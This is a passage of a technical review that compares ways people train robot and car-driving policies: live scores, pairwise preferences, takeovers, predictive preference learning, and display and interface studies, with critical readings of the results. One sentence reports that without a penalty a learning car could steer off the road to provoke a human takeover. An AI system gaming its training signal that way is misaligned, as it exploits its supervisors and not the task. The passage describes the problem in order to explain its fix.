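A trainer might score exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 in the second minute, but −0.1 and −0.5 in the eighth. The trainer prefers exploring both times, but a network that predicts the scores will rate standing still higher if the agent mostly stood still early on and mostly explored later. Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only scores from the same five seconds. Ten scores give 45 pairs, and the method treats the two behaviours in a pair as equally good if their scores differ by less than 5% of the range. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs, with no further work for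 the trainer.

Ji and Chen used the resulting models to continue training in the mazes for 50 minutes after the people had stopped. For the 15 people with the best cognitive scores, this worked better than GUIDE's predicted scores. Across all 50, it did slightly worse in Find Treasure. The best results came from combining all 50 people's models by vote on each pair, which beat even the handwritten reward in both mazes. But this required 50 people to score each maze for ten minutes, more than eight hours of attention in total.

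### Choosing which clips people compare

Pref-GUIDE can only compare moments that are close together. To compare two whole ways of crossing a pavement, people have to watch clips, and it helps to choose pairs whose comparison will be informative. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) introduced FAPL, a method that selects the pairs about which its current reward model is least certain. If the model gives one clip a 95% chance of being preferred, the person's answer provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit at 50%. But a 50% prediction can also mean that the two crossings are equally good, and then asking is a waste of time.

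An untrained robot mostly wanders, so clips of it give people little to choose between. FAPL therefore begins by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations, and adds 500 demonstrations in which the researchers steered it with a keyboard. People compare the demonstrations along with the other clips, so they can prefer another clip to a bad demonstration.

Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons for FAPL and another 1,500 for a version without the exploration and demonstrations. In a simulation with 15 pedestrians, the FAPL robot spent 4.8% of its time within 30 centimetres of a person. The simpler version spent 6.1%, and the best robot trained on a handwritten reward spent 25.1%. That reward penalized closeness only within 20 centimetres, which may explain part of the difference. Both preference-trained versions used the same method to choose pairs for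 comparison, so the experiment does not show how many labels that method saved.

Wang and colleagues then had ten people walk around a physical robot without knowing which policy was driving it. Those who spent more than two seconds within 60 centimetres of the robot found FAPL more comfortable and natural than the alternatives. Those who kept further away noticed little difference in comfort, so people who watch from a distance may be poor judges of comfort.

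### One policy with adjustable settings

With FAPL, the policy has to be retrained as the reward model changes. Dance and Choi (2020), at NAVER LABS Europe, did the slow training once, in advance. Their policy takes seven settings as inputs alongside its sensor readings. Four limit the robot's speed and acceleration when driving and turning. The other three are the shortest acceptable time to a collision, the penalty for going below it and the penalty for an emergency stop. Training in a simulator covers many combinations of these settings, so changing them later changes the robot's behaviour immediately.

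People then only have to help find good settings. A model estimates how much they will like each combination of settings and how uncertain that estimate is. It pairs a combination it predicts they will like with one they might like even more, and updates its estimates after they choose.

Five people made 20 comparisons each to tune a robot that delivered drinks in a café. In a final test, the same five people preferred the tuned settings in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. The alternatives were random settings from a range that an expert considered plausible, so the test does not show that the method beats an expert's best choice. The method needed 100 comparisons, compared with 1,500 for FAPL, but it had only seven numbers to learn, and no combination of them would make our delivery robot keep left.

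People could also state their wishes in words. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe the camera image and another to turn a person's request into a rule, such as staying further from people in a kitchen. A third step turns the rules that apply into weights for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed, which are given to a policy trained in advance.

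Each of the 24 participants stated preferences for four pictures of rooms, not counting a practice picture, for a total of 96 sets. They rated the clarity of the better language model's rules at 6.35 out of 7. The robot did not act on their preferences during the study, so they judged only the rules and explanations.

In separate trials of five runs each, asking the robot to keep its distance increased its average distance from people from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a kitchen. Asking it to be efficient shortened its path through the kitchen by about 30 centimetres but reduced its average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14.

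Describing the scene and updating the weights takes about 13 seconds. The policy keeps driving in the meantime, so the system suits lasting preferences better than sudden changes.

### Five questions about a camera view

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about single camera views instead of pairs of clips. Annotators look at recordings of people driving robots and answer five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot can turn left, can turn right, can slow down, can speed up, and is in immediate danger or behaving badly.

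HALO uses the answers to rank 25 possible actions, made up of five speeds and five rates of turn:

1. The driver's action becomes the reference. If the annotator reports danger, HALO replaces it with a corrective action, usually a slower one with a sharp turn.
2. Each speed v gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the reference speed v*, in proportion to e^(−|v − v*| / τ). Rates of turn get weights in the same way, and the two are multiplied together.
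3. The answers determine τ. A clear preference makes it small, which concentrates the weight near the reference. Without one, τ is larger and the weights are more even.
4. A neural network learns to give the 25 actions rewards in the resulting order, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings.

If the driver was going at 0.6 metres per second and τ is 0.2, a speed of 0.4 gets 37% of the weight given to the driver's speed. If τ is 1, it gets 82%. The weights decrease equally on both sides of the driver's action, so the ranking still depends heavily on what the driver did. The answers mainly change how much a difference in speed counts compared with a difference in turning.

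The recordings contained about 140,000 frames. Annotators could keep their previous answers until something in the scene changed, so they made far fewer than 700,000 separate decisions. The paper does not give the number of annotators.

On a wheeled robot, a policy trained with HALO's reward reached its goal in 8, 9 and 8 out of 10 attempts in three places. The same learning algorithm with a handwritten reward succeeded in only 5, 1 and 0, even though that reward used laser distance measurements. HALO's reward with another learning algorithm led to only 1, 7 and 1 successes, so success depended on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

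### Labels from rules and models

*SPLC* uses rules instead of human raters to label 2,000 pairs of simulated clips. The rules check first for collisions, then for progress towards the goal, and adjust the strength of most labels according to how long the robot spent dangerously close to pedestrians. The table shows how often robots using three learning algorithms reached their goals in 500 simulated tests.

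| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten formula | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Preferences labelled by people | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Preferences labelled by SPLC's rules | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The difference in results between rule-based rewards and human labels is small enough to be chance with IQL, but not with the other two algorithms. However, the tests measured success, collisions and time, which are close to what the rules reward. If the human labels also reflected politeness, these tests would not have measured it.

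A vision-language model, which takes images and text, can judge behaviour from a written description instead of fixed rules. In *Preference VLM* (2025), such a model labels pairs of behaviours, and people label only those for which its confidence seems low. If people had to label one pair in five, FAPL's 1,500 comparisons would fall to 300. But people would never see the pairs that the model labelled incorrectly with high confidence.

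Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well existing vision-language models could reward robots and found that none did well across all the tasks. They then trained their own model. A physical robot learned better from its rewards than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people still worked better than either model's.

### When judging takes less attention than driving

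The labels in these studies came from very different amounts of human work:

| Study | People | Judgements | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 | About 1,200 scores each per maze | People, then a model of each person |
| Ji and Chen | The same 50 | No new ones | People's scores, converted into comparisons |
| FAPL (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | 1,500 comparisons, plus 500 demonstrations by the researchers | People |
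| Dance and Choi | 5 | 100 comparisons | People |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | 24 | 96 sets of preferences | People, interpreted by language models |
| HALO (Seneviratne and colleagues) | Not reported | Five answers for each of 140,000 frames, many carried forward | People |
| *SPLC* | 0 | 2,000 comparisons | Rules |

A supervisor who scores behaviour live doesn't have to drive but still has to watch. GUIDE's trainers had to watch for the full ten minutes, as they would have if they had been waiting to take over, and also had to keep moving the mouse. They could stop only afterwards, when the network took their place.

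Comparisons are easier to fit around other work because the clips are recorded, but they can still take a lot of time in total. If each café clip lasted 20 seconds, the 100 comparisons took 67 minutes, or about 13 minutes per person. If each of FAPL's 35-step clips lasted nine seconds, its 1,500 comparisons took seven and a half hours, not counting the demonstrations. PVP4Real trained physical robots from takeovers within 15 minutes, although on different tasks.

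Comparisons are most likely to save attention when there are only a few settings to adjust, or when many robots can use the result. They also require less skill than demonstrating the task, because a trainer only has to judge the behaviour accurately, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out. Someone who could not steer a four-legged robot through a crowd may still know which of two routes was more considerate. The survey by Zhang and colleagues adds that scores can help a robot outperform the person who demonstrated the task.

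None of these experiments tested scoring or comparison against takeovers on the same task, and none measured the raters' workload. Any claim that judging is less tiring than driving is therefore an inference.

### Judging danger before it happens

A supervisor can prevent a collision by taking over, but not by giving a score, because a score changes what the robot learns and does not stop it. The score also comes too late. With GUIDE's one-second delay, a robot moving at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels 1.4 metres before the score for its action arrives.

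Dangerous behaviour harms no one in simulation. In SPLC's data, 23.6% of the runs ended in a collision, which gave the learner many bad examples. But people or rules then judge how simulated pedestrians react.

HALO offers a partial solution for physical robots. The original recordings showed mostly good driving, so Seneviratne and colleagues added about 100 short runs that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if continued. The questions also let an annotator rule out a left turn without anyone making it. A single camera view can still miss a danger. The trained robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of sight.

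## Experiments in which people take over the controls

To take over well, a supervisor has to notice the problem in time and know what to do about it. A program can do both reliably, so the value of takeovers as a training signal depends on how well people take over.

### Giving the person full control

In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at every step determines whether the car follows the person or the policy. When the driver turns the wheel, the car may not respond for a moment. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this feels like a lag in the steering. People who sense a lag change how they drive and may overcorrect, and the policy then learns from their distorted driving.

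HG-DAgger instead lets the person keep the wheel until they choose to hand it back. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around, and on a test car with virtual obstacles. Each method started with 10,000 recorded steps and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger to avoid collisions and stay on the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more often. This fits Kelly and colleagues' hypothesis about lag. They warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognize and react to danger.

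HG-DAgger does nothing to discourage the robot from needing help. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which adds a penalty for causing a takeover. HACO, like its successor, Proxy Value Propagation, doesn't use a reward. It learns that the person's actions are better than the ones they replaced. Without the penalty, the car could learn to steer off the road when near its edge, because this made the person take over and drive well.

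The cost has to allow for slow reactions. By the time the person takes over, the car may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would then punish the correction. HACO instead uses

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the robot's action and the person's)

where each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the car is accelerating straight ahead when the person brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the car has already started to brake in a straight line, the cost is 0, even if the person brakes harder. The cost applies only to the first step of each takeover. In Li and colleagues' tests, a fixed penalty gave worse results.

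### Learning from places the robot never reached

A timely takeover leaves a gap in the training data. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a bin and the supervisor steers it away in time. The robot now has a correction for the place where the supervisor stepped in, but none for places closer to the bin, because it never reached them. If it later gets closer on its own, it may make the same mistake.

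Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fills this gap with predictions. It works in four steps:

1. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action.
2. The supervisor sees this path as a line of dots, red if it leads to a collision and green if it is safe, and decides whether to take over.
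3. At each step of a takeover, the system records the person's action aₕ and the action aₙ that the robot would have taken. It also predicts the next L situations the robot would have reached by repeating aₙ.
4. It stores a preference for aₕ over aₙ in the current situation and in each of the L predicted ones.

With L set to 4, every hands-on step produces five preferences. The policy learns from them by minimizing

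−log [1 / (1 + e^−(β log π(aₕ | s) − β log π(aₙ | s)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log π(a | s), the scaled log-probability of an action, in place of the total reward of a clip. Training therefore makes the person's action more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward function. A second term trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the situations where they actually drove.

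The method needs both the copying term and the preference term. With a program as supervisor, the full method succeeded in 81% of driving tests, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for preferences alone. The program used the same forecasts to decide when to take over in all these tests, so the gain from 42% to 81% came from the predicted preferences, not from better-timed help.

### How far ahead a correction still applies

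PPL assumes that the person would take the same action in all the predicted situations. For our robot, a gentle left turn may still be right one step later, but eight steps later the robot might be touching the bin and should stop. A longer horizon therefore covers more of the dangerous places, but with less reliable labels.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects. When β is small, the robot's shortfall from the person's own performance is at most a constant times

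√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error. δ_pref measures how much the recorded action pairs differ from those the person and the robot would have chosen in the predicted situations, and δ_dist measures the mismatch between the situations in the preference data and those the trained robot encounters. Increasing L reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref.

The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to determine the best L. In the full version of the theorem, δ_pref is multiplied by at least 2.8 and divided by 2β. With the experiments' β of 0.1 and no training error, a δ_pref of only 0.07 makes the bound no better than assuming the worst possible action at every step.

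Cai and colleagues therefore chose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, the driving simulator used in the AIM tests, success improved as L increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell with longer horizons. Any L from 3 to 5 gave better results after 10,000 training steps than Proxy Value Propagation achieved after 15,000. Four steps last 0.4 seconds, so the labels cover less than half of the path the supervisor sees. For a simulated arm placing a ring over a peg, the researchers used six steps, so a delivery robot would probably need its own setting.

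The predictions do not have to be very accurate. A simple model of the car's motion, which assumes that all other traffic stands still, lowered success only from 81% to 78%. That assumption may be worse on a pavement, where pedestrians can change direction within a second.

### PPL with people at the controls

Five university students with driving licences and video-game experience took part. They practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. In the main experiment, they used a game controller to supervise a car in MetaDrive, and each method trained for 10,000 steps. The table compares the results with those from the simulated supervisor. IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression) and EIL (Expert Intervention Learning) are two other human-gated methods.

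| Method | Gating | Hands-on steps, people | Success, people | Hands-on steps, program | Success, program | Extra hands-on steps with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPL | Human | 2,900 | 76% | 1,800 | 81% | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Human | 4,900 | 46% | 2,500 | 56% | 96% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 3,200 | 45% | 2,900 | 49% | 10% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 3,800 | 36% | 3,200 | 41% | 19% |
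| IWR | Human | 5,200 | 23% | 2,700 | 33% | 93% |
| HACO | Human | 6,300 | 11% | 2,600 | 36% | 142% |
| EIL | Human | 6,900 | 1% | 3,900 | 11% | 77% |

PPL's success rate was 30 percentage points higher than Proxy Value Propagation's, and it needed 41% fewer steps with a person at the controls. Success rates varied by only 7 or 8 points between training runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Copying 20,000 steps of recorded human driving produced a policy that never succeeded, so the robot didn't need fewer corrections just because the task was easy.

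The learning rule's contribution to PPL's advantage with people is less certain. Cai and colleagues do not report whether participants saw the forecast path when they trained the other methods. They used the same ten-step horizon for all the interactive methods, which suggests that participants may have seen the path. If they did not, some of PPL's advantage could have come from displaying the forecast. The tests in which a program took over the controls are more informative on this point, because the program's takeover rule used forecasts for every method.

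The claim about workload has much weaker support. Cai and colleagues present PPL on the project's website as a way to reduce human workload, and write in their paper that the forecasts significantly reduce the supervisor's cognitive burden. But the study did not include a questionnaire, a second task or any other measure of workload. It showed that people drove less, but PPL's supervisors still had to watch all 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes of driving, as they did with Proxy Value Propagation. The dots may have made watching easier by saving people from having to imagine the car's path, or harder by giving them something new to check every second.

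### Where people and programs differed

Results with the simulated supervisor predicted the methods' ranking by success well, with only HACO and IWR changing places when people supervised. They were much worse at predicting how much people would have to drive. With the human-gated methods, people drove for 61% to 142% more steps than the simulated supervisor did. With the two robot-gated methods, the increase was only 10% to 19%, probably because the robot's rule largely determined when help began, whoever provided it.

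Several differences in protocol could have contributed to the gap:

- People began with one or two runs that they drove entirely by themselves.
- The program took over only if the forecast path led to a crash or off the road, or if the car was too slow. People could also take over to teach the car their personal driving preferences.
- The program kept control for ten steps at a time, while people could keep driving for longer.
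- The human drivers were better, succeeding in 95% of their own runs compared with 83% for the program.

The manual runs probably don't explain most of the increase. If they added the same number of steps to every method's total, they added at most about 300, because ThriftyDAgger's total rose by only that much. PPL's total rose by 1,100 and HACO's by 3,700. The number of steps also varied between people. In a training session that Cai and colleagues filmed, one person trained a PPL car with about 1,800 hands-on steps, the same as the program. So people don't always need 2,900 steps, but the program's 1,800 is not a reliable estimate for the average person.

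Results can differ widely even between two programs that take over the controls. In the earlier AIM experiments, Proxy Value Propagation reached 62% success in MetaDrive with 400 hands-on steps, while in the PPL experiments it reached 56% with 2,500. The AIM program took over when its action differed enough from the robot's, rather than when it predicted trouble. Other differences between the driving tests may also have affected the results, but a count of hands-on steps clearly means little unless the takeover rule is known.

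### How good people's corrections are

All these methods assume that the person's action is better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this is true. Eight people with experience of remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, such as picking up a can. This produced 24 training runs and about 40,000 steps of human control. The researchers compared what the person did with what the robot would have done, using action values from a reference policy they had trained separately for each task.

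The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of whole takeovers left the arm further from completing its task than before. The average action during a takeover implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the reference policy's, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary human demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues had expected uninterrupted control to produce high-quality corrections. It may be better than sharing control with a policy, but recovering from a policy's mistake seems to be harder than doing the whole task oneself.

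The comparison scored each action with a learned value function, which estimates how soon the arm would finish if the reference policy continued from there. If a person grasped an object from the left when the reference policy would grasp it from the right, the person's first steps would be scored as mistakes. The percentages may therefore understate how good the corrections were. The value function also doesn't measure whether a movement was safe or considerate.

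If the percentages are roughly right, a rule that treats every correction as ideal will often train the robot toward the worse action. Proxy Value Propagation's +1 and −1 labels would be reversed in about 30% to 48% of cases. Each correction would then carry between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information about which action is better, far less than a perfect comparison. Training could still work if the wrong labels mostly involve actions of nearly equal value. PPL would also copy each mistaken preference to four more situations. This error does not show up in PPL's theorem, which measures the robot's shortfall from the person's performance rather than from the best possible performance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert always knows and demonstrates the optimal correction.

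Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that when people took over, the robot's last action was usually no worse than at other times, but its progress over the previous few steps had stalled or reversed. They used this pattern to build a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in if the value of the situation has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps. On new data, this rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the robot's current action. However, only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted actually happened.

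The participants' task was to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so this pattern may partly reflect how they understood their job. It may not apply to navigation at all, because progress can be a poor guide to whether a robot needs help. Reward-DAgger's rule has the same problem. A delivery robot may have stopped only to let a crowd pass, or it may have been making excellent progress until it was about to step off a kerb.

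### Treating a correction as a suggestion

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, treats a correction as something worth trying. It requires a task reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and learns two action values. The *task value* predicts future task reward and ignores takeovers. The *optimistic value* adds a small bonus b when the person was in control:

target for the task value = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

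target for the optimistic value = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy favours actions with a high optimistic value, and a weak cloning term also pulls it towards the person's actions. If a correction was poor, the task reward can eventually outweigh the bonus. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the training data, so the bonus has less influence.

The second formula uses the task value for the next step so that the bonus does not spread to earlier steps. Suppose the supervisor steers around a bin at square 5 of our corridor. With γ at 0.9, let the task value of steering be 0.5 and the bonus 0.1, which makes the optimistic value 0.6. If the method used only one value, the step from square 4 would get 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which would overvalue the move toward the bin that made the takeover necessary. With two values, the step gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Proxy Value Propagation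 would reward this move and RLIF would penalize it, while Q-OIL evaluates it using the task reward.

Four people then trained simulated arms on two tasks with six methods, in 48 runs total. Q-OIL succeeded more often than the existing methods and needed fewer interventions, while RLIF failed to learn within the limited number of steps. The six methods ranked in the same order with the simulated supervisor based on progress as they did with people. The order differed with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, which made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people.

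When the simulated supervisor's corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned well, including HG-DAgger. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors. Experiments that use a near-perfect simulated supervisor can therefore make methods that copy the supervisor look better than they would with ordinary people.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, address the same problem on a physical robot arm by giving a person's correction less weight once the robot's own action looks equally good.

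The evidence for Q-OIL comes from manipulation, apart from a small demonstration on a 20-by-20 grid with a program as supervisor. Correcting a car in traffic may be easier than guiding a gripper with a joystick-like device, or harder because there is less time. Q-OIL would also need a task reward that captures everything that matters. If our robot is rewarded only for reaching the door, a correction that slows it down to be polite earns a temporary bonus, but the task reward does not support that behavior once takeovers become rare.

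### Helping three robots between card games

The ThriftyDAgger user study measured how takeovers affect a person's other work. Ten participants played a card-matching game between requests for help from three simulated robot arms, which were threading rings over pegs. Each participant tried four methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, a chime called participants to another screen to help, and the robots waited in a queue if several needed help.

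| Method | Successes by the three robots | Takeovers | Hands-on time | Total time | Card pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 365 s | 626 s | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 415 s | 610 s | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 448 s | 613 s | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 533 s | 793 s | Did not play |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of the robots' and participants' work. Its supervisors could ignore the robots for about 260 seconds, while HG-DAgger required attention for the full 793 seconds. The researchers measured this saving in attention with human participants, but the robots' task was not navigation.

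The extra card pairs seem to come mainly from having more time to play. Dividing the average number of pairs by the average time not spent helping gives 7.6 pairs a minute with ThriftyDAgger and 6.4 with both LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger, even though SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. Frequent interruptions may do more harm to work that is harder to resume than a card game.

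Even with ThriftyDAgger, three robots took up 58% of a person's time, so at that rate five would have taken up nearly all of it. ThriftyDAgger also didn't reduce hands-on time in every setting. When Hoque and colleagues trained a single robot, SafeDAgger required less hands-on time.

After trying all four methods, participants rated mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. They gave ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger similar ratings, and rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and more frustrating. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and complained that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in almost the same situation. HG-DAgger received these higher ratings even though it was the only condition without the card game. However, its sessions lasted almost three minutes longer, and participants had to rate all four methods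 from memory.

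## Experiments that change the supervisor's interface

A supervisor can judge only what the display shows and respond only in the ways the controls allow. Most of the takeover experiments varied the learning method and kept the screens and controls similar. Predictive Preference Learning shows the supervisor the car's forecast path but does not test the effect of that display separately. Other researchers have shown people the same behaviour on different displays, or replaced scores and takeovers with direction keys, facial expressions and brain signals.

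### Virtual reality against a flat screen

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the display affects people's preferences. They showed each of 31 people 25 pairs of robot routes on three displays: a virtual-reality (VR) headset, a video from above, and a video from the position of a person standing in the scene. The order of the displays was random.

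Participants liked VR best. They felt more confident in their judgements with VR than with either video and found the work less boring, and about nine in ten ranked VR first for intention to use. No display was significantly easier to use. The study did not use a standard measure of workload.

A person's choices in VR matched their choices on each of the two flat-screen videos about 69% of the time. Their choices on the two videos matched each other 67% of the time, so choices in VR differed from those on video no more than choices on the two videos differed from each other.

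How much of the disagreement came from the display is unclear, because nobody judged the same pair twice on the same one. Suppose a person always prefers the same route but, on any display, picks it only 81% of the time. Two of their answers will then agree with probability

0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69

Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain all of it. However, when people changed their minds, the routes they preferred on the flat screens tended to be shorter and straighter and to pass closer to the person. Random slips would not favor one kind of route over another. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically, because they had not controlled how the routes in each pair differed.

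They then trained a policy for each display on its 775 comparisons, combined with a handwritten reward, and ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation.

| Source of the preferences | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Travel time | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VR | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s | 5.8% |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s | 4.9% |
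| None (handwritten reward only) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s | 5.2% |

The policy trained on overhead video passed 13 centimetres closer to the person than the VR policy, and slightly closer than the policy trained without preferences. With only one policy per display, randomness in training could account for some of these differences. The differences in collisions are small enough to be due to chance.

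A second experiment gives better evidence that an overhead view hides discomfort. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people rated the same robot routes from above and through the eyes of two pedestrians. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearer pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the farther one. People found the routes significantly more disturbing from the nearer pedestrian's view than from either other view, by just under half a standard deviation. The nearer view also scored lower for sociability than the farther one, but the difference in sociability between the nearer and overhead views could be due to chance.

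Raters who watch our delivery robot from above may therefore approve a pass that the person being passed dislikes. The learned reward then reflects the raters' tolerance, and further training on it will not reveal the problem.

Agrawal and colleagues also had the robot nod at the participant. This raised its sociability ratings in both pedestrian views but did not make it significantly less disturbing. The robot slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so the slowing may have helped as much as the nod.

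VR still differs from a real pavement. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2022), de Heuvel's group had 24 non-experts teach a robot by demonstration in VR. The participants then mostly found the physical robot comfortable and the change from the virtual one very natural. This supports using VR, but it does not show that demonstrations on a flat screen would have taught the robot less well.

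VR also lets researchers pause the scene to collect feedback. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses ratings from people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments so that they could rate how competent the robot seemed and how clear its intentions were. Each rating is paired with the preceding eight seconds of behaviour, so, unlike TAMER and GUIDE, the learner does not have to estimate the person's reaction time. The drawback is that the method interrupts people, which would not be possible on a busy pavement.

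### Explaining a bad score

Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the trainer explain a bad score. The explanation goes from the trainer to the robot and takes one of two forms:

- A different action would have been good in this situation ("you should have turned left").
- The same action would have been good in a different situation ("going straight would have been fine without the bin").

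If our robot has eight steering angles, a bad score for going straight leaves seven possible alternatives, while the first kind of explanation specifies one. The model learns to give a low score to what the robot did and a high score to the alternative. An additional term in the training error increases the distance between the model's internal representations of the two.

In three simulated tasks, including finding a goal on a grid, explanations that named a better action made TAMER learn faster, mostly early in training. These explanations still helped when some feedback was random. Explanations that described a different situation were less reliable. Unrelated correct examples helped less than explanations, so the gain did not come only from more data.

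The trainer in all these tests was a program, and Karalus and Lindner did not measure mental workload. Fewer interactions can still take more effort. Suppose a person needs to give either 300 plain scores at one second each, or 150 scores at the same speed plus an explanation for each of the 60 bad ones. If each explanation takes four seconds, the total rises from 300 seconds to 390. If each takes one second, the total falls to 210. Only an experiment with people could show which estimate is more realistic.

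### Saying only which way to move

A person may know that a drone should fly lower without knowing how much lower. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use only the direction of a correction. Their robot does not learn by reinforcement. It plans a short way ahead and picks the cheapest motion ξ that satisfies a safety rule, g(ξ) ≤ 0, where

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ)

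The designers choose the features of the motion, φ, and the robot has to learn their weights, θ. It starts with a region of possible weights and acts on a set near the middle of that region. When the person presses "down", the method assumes that moving down would improve the motion by the person's own standard, and discards all the weights under which it would not.

Each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining region, where r is the number of weights. With two weights, ten corrections leave at most a thousandth of the region. With 20 weights, ten corrections could leave 60%, so the guarantee is much weaker for complicated rules.

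Fifteen students tested the method in two simulated games and on a physical arm. In one game, they pressed keys to teach a drone to fly through a gate whose position it had not been given. A trial succeeded if the drone then reached six targets in a row without a collision, and failed if the participant gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. The physical arm had to pour water into a sink as it moved, and the students pushed it by hand instead of pressing keys.

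| Task | Trials | Success | Corrections per successful trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone through a gate | 150 | 89.3% ± 7.7 | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 150 | 89.3% ± 11.2 | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Physical arm pouring water | 75 | 84.0% ± 16.7 | 6.9 ± 3.3 |

If the ± figures for success are standard deviations between people, the average success rate for similar students is probably between 85% and 94% in the drone game and between 75% and 93% with the physical arm. The correction counts exclude failed trials. If each failed drone trial used 25 corrections, the drone game took about 19 corrections per success when failed trials are included.

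Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to wrong key presses. A wrong press can permanently discard the correct weights, although averaging several corrections before each cut reduces the risk. The drone also learned only what people had corrected. All the targets were above the gate, so it learned where the top edge was and would probably hit the bottom edge on its way to a lower target. Similarly, our delivery robot would learn little about one kerb from corrections near the other.

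The evidence that using only a correction's direction works better than also using its size comes from a simulated pendulum, where a program gave the corrections. The direction-only method needed about 12 corrections, and a method that also used size needed about 240. People did not try both methods, and the study did not measure their workload.

### Faces read as scores

Passive channels remove the key press. In the museum study by Li and colleagues, a model used each trainer's facial expressions in the two seconds around a key press to predict whether the press was praise or punishment. It was right 66% of the time for ordinary trainers, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70% for trainers told that their expressions counted, 73% for those shown a leaderboard of their companions' scores, and 78% for those given both.

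The researchers tested the model on people whose faces it had not seen in training, so it needed no calibration for each person. But its task was easier than a live system's, because a key press had already marked when the trainer made a judgement. A live system would also have to recognize when a smile had nothing to do with the robot.

The accuracy of the predictions had a large effect on learning. In the replayed training, agents trained on predictions from the first three groups did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. Agents trained on predictions from the fourth group scored around 10 in the game, compared with around 20 for agents trained on the actual praise and punishment. Trainers who had been told to use their faces pressed the keys about as often as the others, so the extra channel did not reduce their manual work.

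### Brain signals and calibration

When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*. According to Poole and Lee, the signal has a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500, which is soon enough to identify a particular movement.

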